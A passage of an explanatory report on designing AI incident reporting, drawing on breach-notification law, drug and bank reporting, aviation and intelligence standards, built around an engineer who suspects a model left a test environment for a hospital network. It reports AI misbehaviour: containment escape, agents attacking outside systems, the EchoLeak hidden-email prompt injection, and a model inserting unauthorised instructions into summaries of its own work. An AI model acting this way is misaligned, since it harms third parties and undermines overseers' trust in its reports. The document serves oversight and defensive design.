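Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to tell a regulator about a personal data breach after becoming "aware" of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Unlike the AI Code, the GDPR has detailed official guidance on when a company is aware. Regulators consider it aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate for a short period, and the 72 hours do not run during this time. It must begin investigating promptly and should extend the investigation only in exceptional cases.

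A company does not have to be equally sure of every fact about an incident. If an employee loses an unencrypted memory stick, the company may never learn whether a stranger read it, but it must still treat the loss as a breach because it is reasonably certain that the data are gone. Likewise, the engineer's company could be sure that forty megabytes left the building but unsure whether the hospital received them.

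The GDPR also requires a contractor that handles data for another company to tell that company about a breach without first judging the risk to the people concerned, because the other company has to make that judgment. An AI developer and a hospital could divide the work similarly. The developer is well placed to establish that its model connected to the network, but the hospital would assess the risk to patients because it knows which machines keep them alive.

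NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers operators of essential services, including many hospitals and energy companies. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and say whether they suspect a malicious act. A fuller notice follows within 72 hours, and a final report generally within a month of that notice. An incident can be significant if it could cause severe disruption, even if it hasn't yet. Operators can therefore send the first warning while unsure of the cause and the eventual harm, but they still need to know that an incident has happened.

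A planned US rule for critical infrastructure, under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, would give companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident once they "reasonably believe" it has occurred. They would add information later. The incident would have to actually endanger systems or data, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), so a near miss would probably not count. The rule could cover about 316,000 organisations. The federal cybersecurity agency sent the final version for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). In November, National Law Review expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

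Neither "reasonable belief" nor "reasonable certainty" is defined as a percentage, though the first sounds weaker. A cautious lawyer might read the first as 50 per cent and the second as 80, while another might see no difference. Both figures are far above the 1 per cent at which the engineer should tell her manager. A company that uses its legal threshold for internal reports will learn of incidents much too late.

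Nuclear plants avoid some of this vagueness by deciding in advance what counts as an emergency. Under American rules in 2025, plants had to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of instruments showing that conditions had passed a preset level. They had to tell the federal regulator within an hour of declaring it. Engineers had chosen the levels, so operators did not have to estimate a probability during those minutes. A plant could formally retract a notification if a later review showed that the event had not qualified.

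### When recipients get too many reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its rule on reporting cases from drug trials partly because companies had been sending regulators and doctors large numbers of individual cases that nobody could interpret. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), a New England Journal of Medicine article about the revision, warned that such reports could distract their readers from real safety problems. The revised rule clarified how much evidence of causation a company needs before it reports a case.

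The change did not have the effect the agency wanted. The FDA's cancer and blood-disease office received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. The number of reports per drug under study seems to have risen slightly after the new rule. The office audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and found that 22, or 14 per cent, were informative. Meredith Chuk, a medical officer there, said the volume made valid warnings much harder to detect, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*.

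That 14 per cent is close to the 16 per cent in the invented example, but the two figures measure different things. An alert in the example is either true or false, whereas many of the drug reports described real illnesses from which regulators learned nothing about the drug. The drug figure is still a warning that companies can send mostly useless reports even under a rule that asks for evidence.

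Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, agreed that companies over-report partly because of "anxiety over not reporting something", but said this fear of punishment was not the main reason, according to WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting Rule* (2022). Researchers found that most companies hadn't changed their approach. A clearer rule may have little effect if staff keep using the old procedure.

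Banking is a better example of defensive reporting. American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime, and regulators can penalise those that don't. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in the previous year. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The share of useful reports is probably higher, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, and the institute's members would benefit from lighter rules. But the economist Előd Takáts has argued that heavy fines for missed reports can make the system less informative, because banks start reporting transactions they barely suspect and investigators can no longer treat a report as a sign of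 real suspicion.

An AI regulator could create the same problem if it punished every missed incident but never asked about useless reports. A developer would then send the state all 118 alerts, and possibly many of the other 1,882.

The EU is now trying to reduce the number of minor data-breach reports. In October, its member states agreed on a proposal under which companies would notify a regulator only if a breach was likely to create a *high* risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had supported both changes when the Commission proposed them, according to Clifford Chance (2026). The changes are not yet law, and negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy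 concerns* reported. The changes would raise the severity threshold but not the evidence threshold, since a company would still need only reasonable certainty that the breach had occurred. Raising the severity threshold is probably also a better way to reduce the number of AI incident reports than requiring stronger evidence, because it removes trivial reports but keeps serious ones that are still unconfirmed.

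A scheme with a low threshold can also receive too few reports. The UK's Yellow Card scheme for drug side effects accepts reports based on suspicion alone, but busy people still have to fill in the form. In 2018, hospital pharmacists sent 11 per cent fewer reports than the year before, and family doctors sent 4 per cent fewer, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card*, an appeal to reverse the decline.

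### What nine industries suggest about design

Wei and Heim offer a way to compare such systems. From research on AI governance and incident reporting, they developed seven dimensions of design:

- whether the system exists for learning or for holding companies accountable
- who sends and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to actual harm
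- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards

They then applied these to selected reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

None of the seven dimensions covers how sure the reporter must be. The closest is how far the danger has developed, but a reporter can be certain about a near miss and unsure about a death. Wei and Heim address uncertainty another way, suggesting that a mandatory first report soon after discovery may be appropriate for severe AI incidents, with details and findings to follow. They did not weigh the overall benefits and drawbacks of reporting, and they studied only American reporting systems, so their work is more useful for designing a reporting channel than for setting a probability threshold.

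Several of Wei and Heim's findings affect the quantities in the rule. Aviation's confidential reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes the reporters' names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. These protections make reporting less risky for a pilot who isn't sure that what she saw matters. In a survey of healthcare providers they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

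The aviation model doesn't always work in other industries. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be equally reluctant, since they compete intensely and already withhold technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies.

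Companies can interpret vague thresholds to their own advantage. When American car-safety regulators were unclear about which documents on defects they wanted, manufacturers denied that the problems were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for the same problems. An overly precise exemption can also create a loophole. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. An AI law that exempted "sealed" test environments could encourage similar underreporting.

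### Which differences matter for AI

AI incidents can unfold quickly, which is one reason to set a lower threshold for them than for data breaches. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, so a company that used its full 72 hours could have given notice after the attack was over. Most of L may be lost in the first few hours. Speed is a weaker reason when the intrusion is already over, as the Medicare access seemed to be.

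Under most cybersecurity rules, the company whose systems were hit reports the incident, and it can inspect those systems. An AI developer whose model entered somebody else's systems has more reason to exaggerate C and may need the victim's help to raise p. Other industries have found a second source useful. Wei and Heim cite researchers' estimate that aviation's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff contributed 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent from other sources. A hospital could add much more than that to a developer's single log, so it makes more sense to require reasonable certainty before a report to a regulator than before the first call to a victim.

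Medicines regulators can also accept weak reports and wait for a pattern, because thousands of people may take the same drug, whereas a model may break out of a particular test only once. Pooling reports from several developers could reveal a shared weakness, but it will rarely establish, on the night of a suspected incident, whether a particular model has got into a particular hospital's computer systems.

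The threshold also depends on how well the recipient can handle reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that government recipients need secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to respond. They include near misses among the events that developers could report, and suggest sending reports of cyber and biological risks to agencies that specialise in them. C is small when an expert can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, so a company can send her doubtful reports that would overwhelm a general inbox. The FDA's experience suggests that even specialists can handle only so many of these.

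The least understood difference is how often AI alerts are real. The invented example assumed that 1 per cent are. If the true figure were 0.1 per cent, the same check would pass on about 102 alerts, 2 of them real, and the company could barely justify waking a manager. At 10 per cent, it would pass on 280 alerts, 190 of them real, and the company should contact outsiders straight away. No developer has published the figure, and it probably varies a lot between a test of hacking ability and a customer's coding assistant.

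A developer could start measuring how accurately its staff judge incident reports by asking them to write down a probability with each serious report and later recording which reports proved true. If one in three of the reports rated at 5 per cent proved true, the company would know that staff had been underestimating the risk and that it had been warning outsiders, such as hospitals, too late.

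## Keeping unverified information apart from decisions

A probability written on a report is useful only if it reaches the decision-maker with the report. Colleagues may drop it as they summarise, forward and discuss the report, so the decision-maker can take a 5 per cent suspicion for a fact or an order, or never hear of it. If this usually happened to early reports, it would be a good reason to confirm incidents before escalating them.

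### How reports go wrong on the way up

Retelling tends to remove doubt. In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had people describe a picture to one another in turn, and about 70 per cent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. A word like "may" is easily lost. Suppose the engineer writes that one log lists a hospital's address and that the logging tool has been wrong before. Her manager tells his director that a log shows traffic to a hospital, without mentioning the tool's past errors. The director then tells the chief executive that a model got into a hospital.

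Several reports can also come from a single source. Before the Iraq war, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. That many reports can look like a great deal of evidence, even when they all rely on one man's word.

The engineer's case shows how large this error can be. The firewall's record raised her estimate from 5 per cent to 40 per cent, which multiplied the odds by about 12.7 (from 1:19 to 2:3). Suppose three people mention the record in separate messages, and the chief executive mistakes the messages for three independent findings. If she starts at 5 per cent and multiplies the odds by 12.7 three times, she gets 99 per cent, although the evidence supports only 40 per cent.

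A company can mistake its own leaked suspicion for independent confirmation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that follow the EU's Code must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that two of the main databases take their incidents from news articles. If an employee's suspicion leaks to a journalist and a database records the article, the company may find it there and count it as outside evidence.

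Silence is also easy to misread. If the engineer's manager hasn't answered by midnight, she may conclude that he has looked at the log and isn't worried, when he is actually asleep. A reply that reads "received, not yet reviewed" takes a few seconds and prevents this misunderstanding. The manager may also see that she copied in two directors and assume that one of them is dealing with it, which can be avoided by naming one person who has to answer.

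People sometimes think they have permission when nobody has given it. At Tenerife airport in 1977, a controller read a KLM crew the route they should fly after take-off. The captain began his take-off run in fog without clearance, and his aircraft hit another on the runway, killing 583 people. Under international rules, controllers now use the word "take-off" only to give or cancel a take-off clearance, and otherwise say "departure". An AI company could similarly reserve the word "approved" for decisions recorded in a log.

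### Reports that never arrive

Suppose a report has to pass through three managers, and each forwards 80 per cent of the reports that should go up. The chance that such a report reaches the top is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so about half are lost even though each manager forwards most of them. For 90 per cent to reach the top, each manager would have to forward about 97 per cent.

Adding a second route is easier than finding near-perfect managers. If the engineer also writes directly to a duty officer who acts on 80 per cent of such reports, a report fails only when both routes fail, which happens about 10 per cent of the time (0.49 × 0.2). This assumes that the routes fail independently, but people on both routes may ignore the same report if they all distrust the same logging tool. Both copies of a report should carry the same reference number so that nobody counts them as two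 reports.

### Evidence, judgment and stated confidence

American intelligence agencies have had to deal with most of these problems. The National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers, lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports express uncertainty properly. The current rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

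ODNI requires analysts to separate the information they received from their assumptions and judgments. They must state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they also name signs that would change their judgment, and they explain why when a judgment changes. They should describe how good their sources are, which in the engineer's case would mean mentioning the phantom entries.

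ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something happened or will happen. Confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. This is sensible, because someone who reads "we have high confidence that an intrusion is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "intrusion". The engineer could write that the chance of an intrusion is 5 per cent, then add in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because she has only one log. Her manager would then know that the estimate might change a lot by morning.

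For likelihood, analysts choose from two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly discourages mixing them.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

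This scale does not suit incident reports well. The engineer's 5 per cent falls on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and either phrase could lead a busy manager to stop reading, even though 5 per cent is five times the threshold at which he should be told. The scale also has no term for chances below 1 per cent, which can matter for the most serious events.

Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the ideas behind ICD 203 also apply in private companies. Intelligence analysts must train in the standards every year, but few on-call engineers will have had any such training, so a company would probably need a much shorter version.

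### How differently people read "likely"

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. An official who read the estimate told Kent he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

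In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people online statements containing the ICD 203 terms and asked what probability each statement conveyed. Without any guide, 32 per cent of the answers matched the official ranges. When the range appeared in brackets after the term, 66 per cent did. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made no substantial difference. Defining "likely" in an appendix to a company's incident plan will therefore probably not help readers much.

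When David Budescu and colleagues tested probability phrases from climate reports in 24 countries, readers similarly took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the writers intended. Adding numbers brought readers' interpretations nearer to the intended meaning. If executives read incident reports in the same way, "very unlikely" could alarm them too much and "very likely" too little.

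These participants were mostly members of the public with no emergency to handle, so executives may do better or worse. About a third of the answers in Wintle's experiment were wrong even when participants could see the numbers. Still, writing "5 per cent" takes no longer than "very unlikely", and it leaves less room for misunderstanding.

### Separate roles for informing and deciding

People are less likely to mistake a report for an order if they know who gives the orders. Fire services in California developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after several agencies had struggled to work together on wildfires. American emergency services now use it widely. An incident commander sets the objectives and approves the plan. Planning staff collect and assess information, operations staff carry out the work, and a public information officer handles the press, with the commander's approval.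 Each responder answers to one supervisor. When command changes hands, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, and the responders learn who is in charge.

On a Friday night, one person at an AI company may have to fill several of these roles. Separating them still helps the engineer, who can tell the commander that a hospital may be affected. Nobody should take this as an instruction to call the hospital, because she isn't the commander.

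Some of Nelson and colleagues' recommendations are similar to this system, though they don't prescribe it. Organisations should consider appointing a lead for each incident, and should give people the authority their responsibilities require. For each incident, staff should keep a summary and track the next steps and the status and expected timing of every assigned action. They should also record the facts they find and the actions they take. These records need protection from tampering and unauthorised readers, since they may describe unrepaired flaws.

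The commander will normally work for management, though, so staff still need a protected route around it.

### What an AI incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues start from what an investigator needs to find a cause. They group the information into activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. For each group, they separate what belongs in the report from what the developer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

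| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with timestamps |
| System documentation | The exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Training details, test results and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do and what access it needs | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access and what errors occurred |

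Their example of why the logs matter is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices described what had happened but left out the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they were not the user's and obeyed anyway. The engineer faces a similar question, because the NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident depends on whether somebody instructed the model to send the data.

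Logs can also be lost. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic deleted customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, though it could keep them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer when an incident needs investigation. According to act legal, the EU's Code requires companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this will not help if nobody saved the logs.

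*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, aims instead to let governments compare incidents across countries. It reduces 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. The original criteria covered the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the model and its task, among other things. The framework applies to incidents, which have led to harm, and to hazards, which could plausibly do so. Neither term fits the engineer's log very well, because she is unsure what has already happened.

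The European Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, companies may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, and the level of detail should match the severity. A reader might mistake five incidents in one report for five independent pieces of evidence, so the company should say whether they share a source.

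All of these formats are for people who will study an incident later or oversee the company. The seven items in the EU's first report don't include a probability or the name of anyone with the authority to decide what to do next. An on-call team needs both, so it should probably write a short note for the decision-maker first, attach the logs when it can, and use the note and logs to fill in the official form.

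### A first note and its correction

Here is how the engineer's note might look, with a second version the next morning.

| | Version 1, Friday 21:40 | Version 2, Saturday 09:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; replaces version 1 |
| Observation | One log lists 40 MB leaving the test environment at 21:10 for a hospital's address | The firewall's separate record lists the same transfer |
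| Inference | The model may have entered the hospital's network | Same |
| Assumption | The test environment had no outside connection | Withdrawn: a colleague left a connection open on Friday afternoon |
| Probability that the inference is true | 5% | 40% |
| Confidence in that estimate | Low: one log, from a tool that has produced phantom entries | Moderate: two separate records, but nothing from the hospital |
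| Unknowns | Whether any data left, what it was, whether it arrived | What the data was, whether it arrived, what the model did there |
| Evidence that would help | Firewall record, colleague's account | Model's transcript, hospital's logs |
| Decision requested | Ask the hospital to keep tonight's network records and change one password | Ask the hospital to disconnect the affected machines and search its records |
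| Who may decide | Duty incident officer | Head of security |
| Answer needed by | 22:15; if none, phone the deputy | 10:00; if none, phone the deputy |

Under the threshold rule, a probability of 5 per cent is enough for the limited request, but the larger one has to wait until Saturday, when the probability is 40 per cent.

Version 2 lists the withdrawn assumption because somebody may already have relied on it. A director who read on Friday that the environment was sealed might have told a colleague that an escape was impossible. If the engineer deleted the line, the director would have no reason to correct what he said. For the same reason, she should send version 2 to everyone who received version 1, including the hospital if the company has called it.

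The company records its decisions in a separate log.

| Time | Decision | Who decided | Based on | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 21:45 | Pause the run and cut the outside connection | On-call engineer, under standing authority | Version 1 | Saturday 09:00 |
| Friday 22:10 | Make the limited request to the hospital | Duty incident officer | Version 1 | When version 2 arrives |
| Saturday 09:50 | Make the larger request to the hospital | Head of security | Version 2 | Saturday 18:00 |
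| Saturday 09:50 | **None yet** on reporting to a regulator | General counsel must decide | Version 2 | Saturday 14:00 |
| Saturday 09:50 | **None yet** on a public statement | Chief executive must decide | Version 2 | Saturday 18:00 |

The last two rows may be the most useful. Anyone who hears a rumour that the company is "going public" can check the log and see that nobody has decided to. The evidence column also shows which decisions to review when a note changes. If version 3 reported that the hospital had found nothing, the head of security would know that her request relied on an estimate that was now too high.

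Company lawyers may dislike such a log because a court could order the company to hand it over. But the log would show that the company judged a decision reasonable on the evidence it had on Friday night, and did not claim to know more than it did. Without it, people would have to reconstruct this from memory and scattered emails.

### What the on-call team may do at once

The engineer can pause the run before anyone answers her, because a colleague can undo the pause later. She shouldn't call the hospital on her own authority if the duty officer can answer within minutes, because nobody can take back the call.

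| The on-call team may do this at once | A named officer must decide this |
|---|---|
| Copy and protect the logs | Delete files or rebuild a machine |
| Pause a test run and save its state | Restart the run |
| Cut the test environment's outside connection | Shut down a service that customers use |
| Suspend the agent's passwords | Let the agent continue under observation |
| Phone colleagues to check the facts | Contact an outside organisation, regulator or journalist |

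Pausing a run is usually safer than switching off the machine, which can erase evidence held in its memory. Letting an agent continue may produce more evidence, but it is also dangerous. Nelson and colleagues warn that an intruder could get into other systems while a company watches, and they want the response team to consult the legal department before letting an intruder continue. Letting an agent run when it may already be in a hospital's network seems at least as risky.

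They also suggest deciding how long each containment measure should last, for example a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. For an AI agent, the end of that period should prompt a review rather than an automatic restart, because under the October practices leadership decides whether to restart the run.

A pause in a large training run is easy to reverse, but a mistaken one wastes expensive computing time, and an engineer who has caused one may hesitate the next time. The company should therefore say in advance that it will not punish a reasonable pause. Waiting for an officer can also cause irreversible harm. If neither the duty officer nor the deputy answers within, say, thirty minutes, the senior person on call should be able to make the limited request to the hospital. The company should authorise this in advance so that nobody has to treat silence as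 permission.

### Reports that AI systems write or filter

Software will often read the logs before any engineer does. Nelson and colleagues recommend technical filters because companies record far more events than people can read, and OpenAI used AI this way in the review that found the Medicare access. An AI system may also draft the note. It might fill in every field more reliably than a tired engineer, but it can leave out a "may" as easily as a manager can, and its fluent prose can make a guess look like a finding.

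AI-written notes therefore need the same labels for observation, inference and probability. They also need the name and version of the system that wrote them, a list of the records it used, and a statement of whether a person has checked those records. Two AI summaries of the same log count as one source. Summaries written by the same model may contain the same mistakes, even if they draw on different logs.

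Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a task, but caution that they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. An engineer who finds "I am allowed to use this connection" in a trace has observed that the model wrote those words, but can only infer that the model used the connection for that reason. The model under suspicion should not write its own incident report, especially since OpenAI has found a model putting unauthorised instructions into summaries of its own work.

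Instructions in a report are more dangerous when another AI agent reads them. A person who reads "disconnect the hospital server" in a summary can ask who decided that, but an agent with access to the server might disconnect it without asking. A company can reduce this risk by letting agents act only on entries in the decision log, and by preventing the agents that write reports from editing the log.

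Filters that sort alerts create a further problem, because readers never see what the software discarded. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log the inputs and outputs of each component of an agent, including its filters. Logging the alert filters in the same way would help. The writer of a note could then report how many alerts the software examined and how many it passed on, and somebody could read a random sample of those it discarded.

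### Whether forms slow people down

An engineer who thinks a model is inside a hospital's network should be cutting the connection, and an eleven-row form would distract from that. Long forms can also discourage people from reporting at all. A box marked "probability" may produce false precision, because a written guess of 5 per cent looks like a measurement.

These complaints are fair when the form is badly designed. The engineer can first cut the connection and phone the duty officer, who can write the note during the call. She can say what she saw, what she fears and what she needs in one minute. The other rows can be filled in later, as the EU allows for information missing from a first report. The confidence row also helps with false precision by showing that the 5 per cent figure comes from a single doubtful log.

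Preparation can also save time. Nelson and colleagues think that choosing containment measures by hand may be "easier and faster" if an organisation already has criteria and procedures. They offer this as guidance, not as a measured result, but medicine has better evidence. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, and spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Doctors also hand over patients every day, whereas most engineers will rarely report a suspected break-in. An AI company can time staff in a practice incident to see whether its own form causes delays, and then remove any row that nobody used to make a decision.
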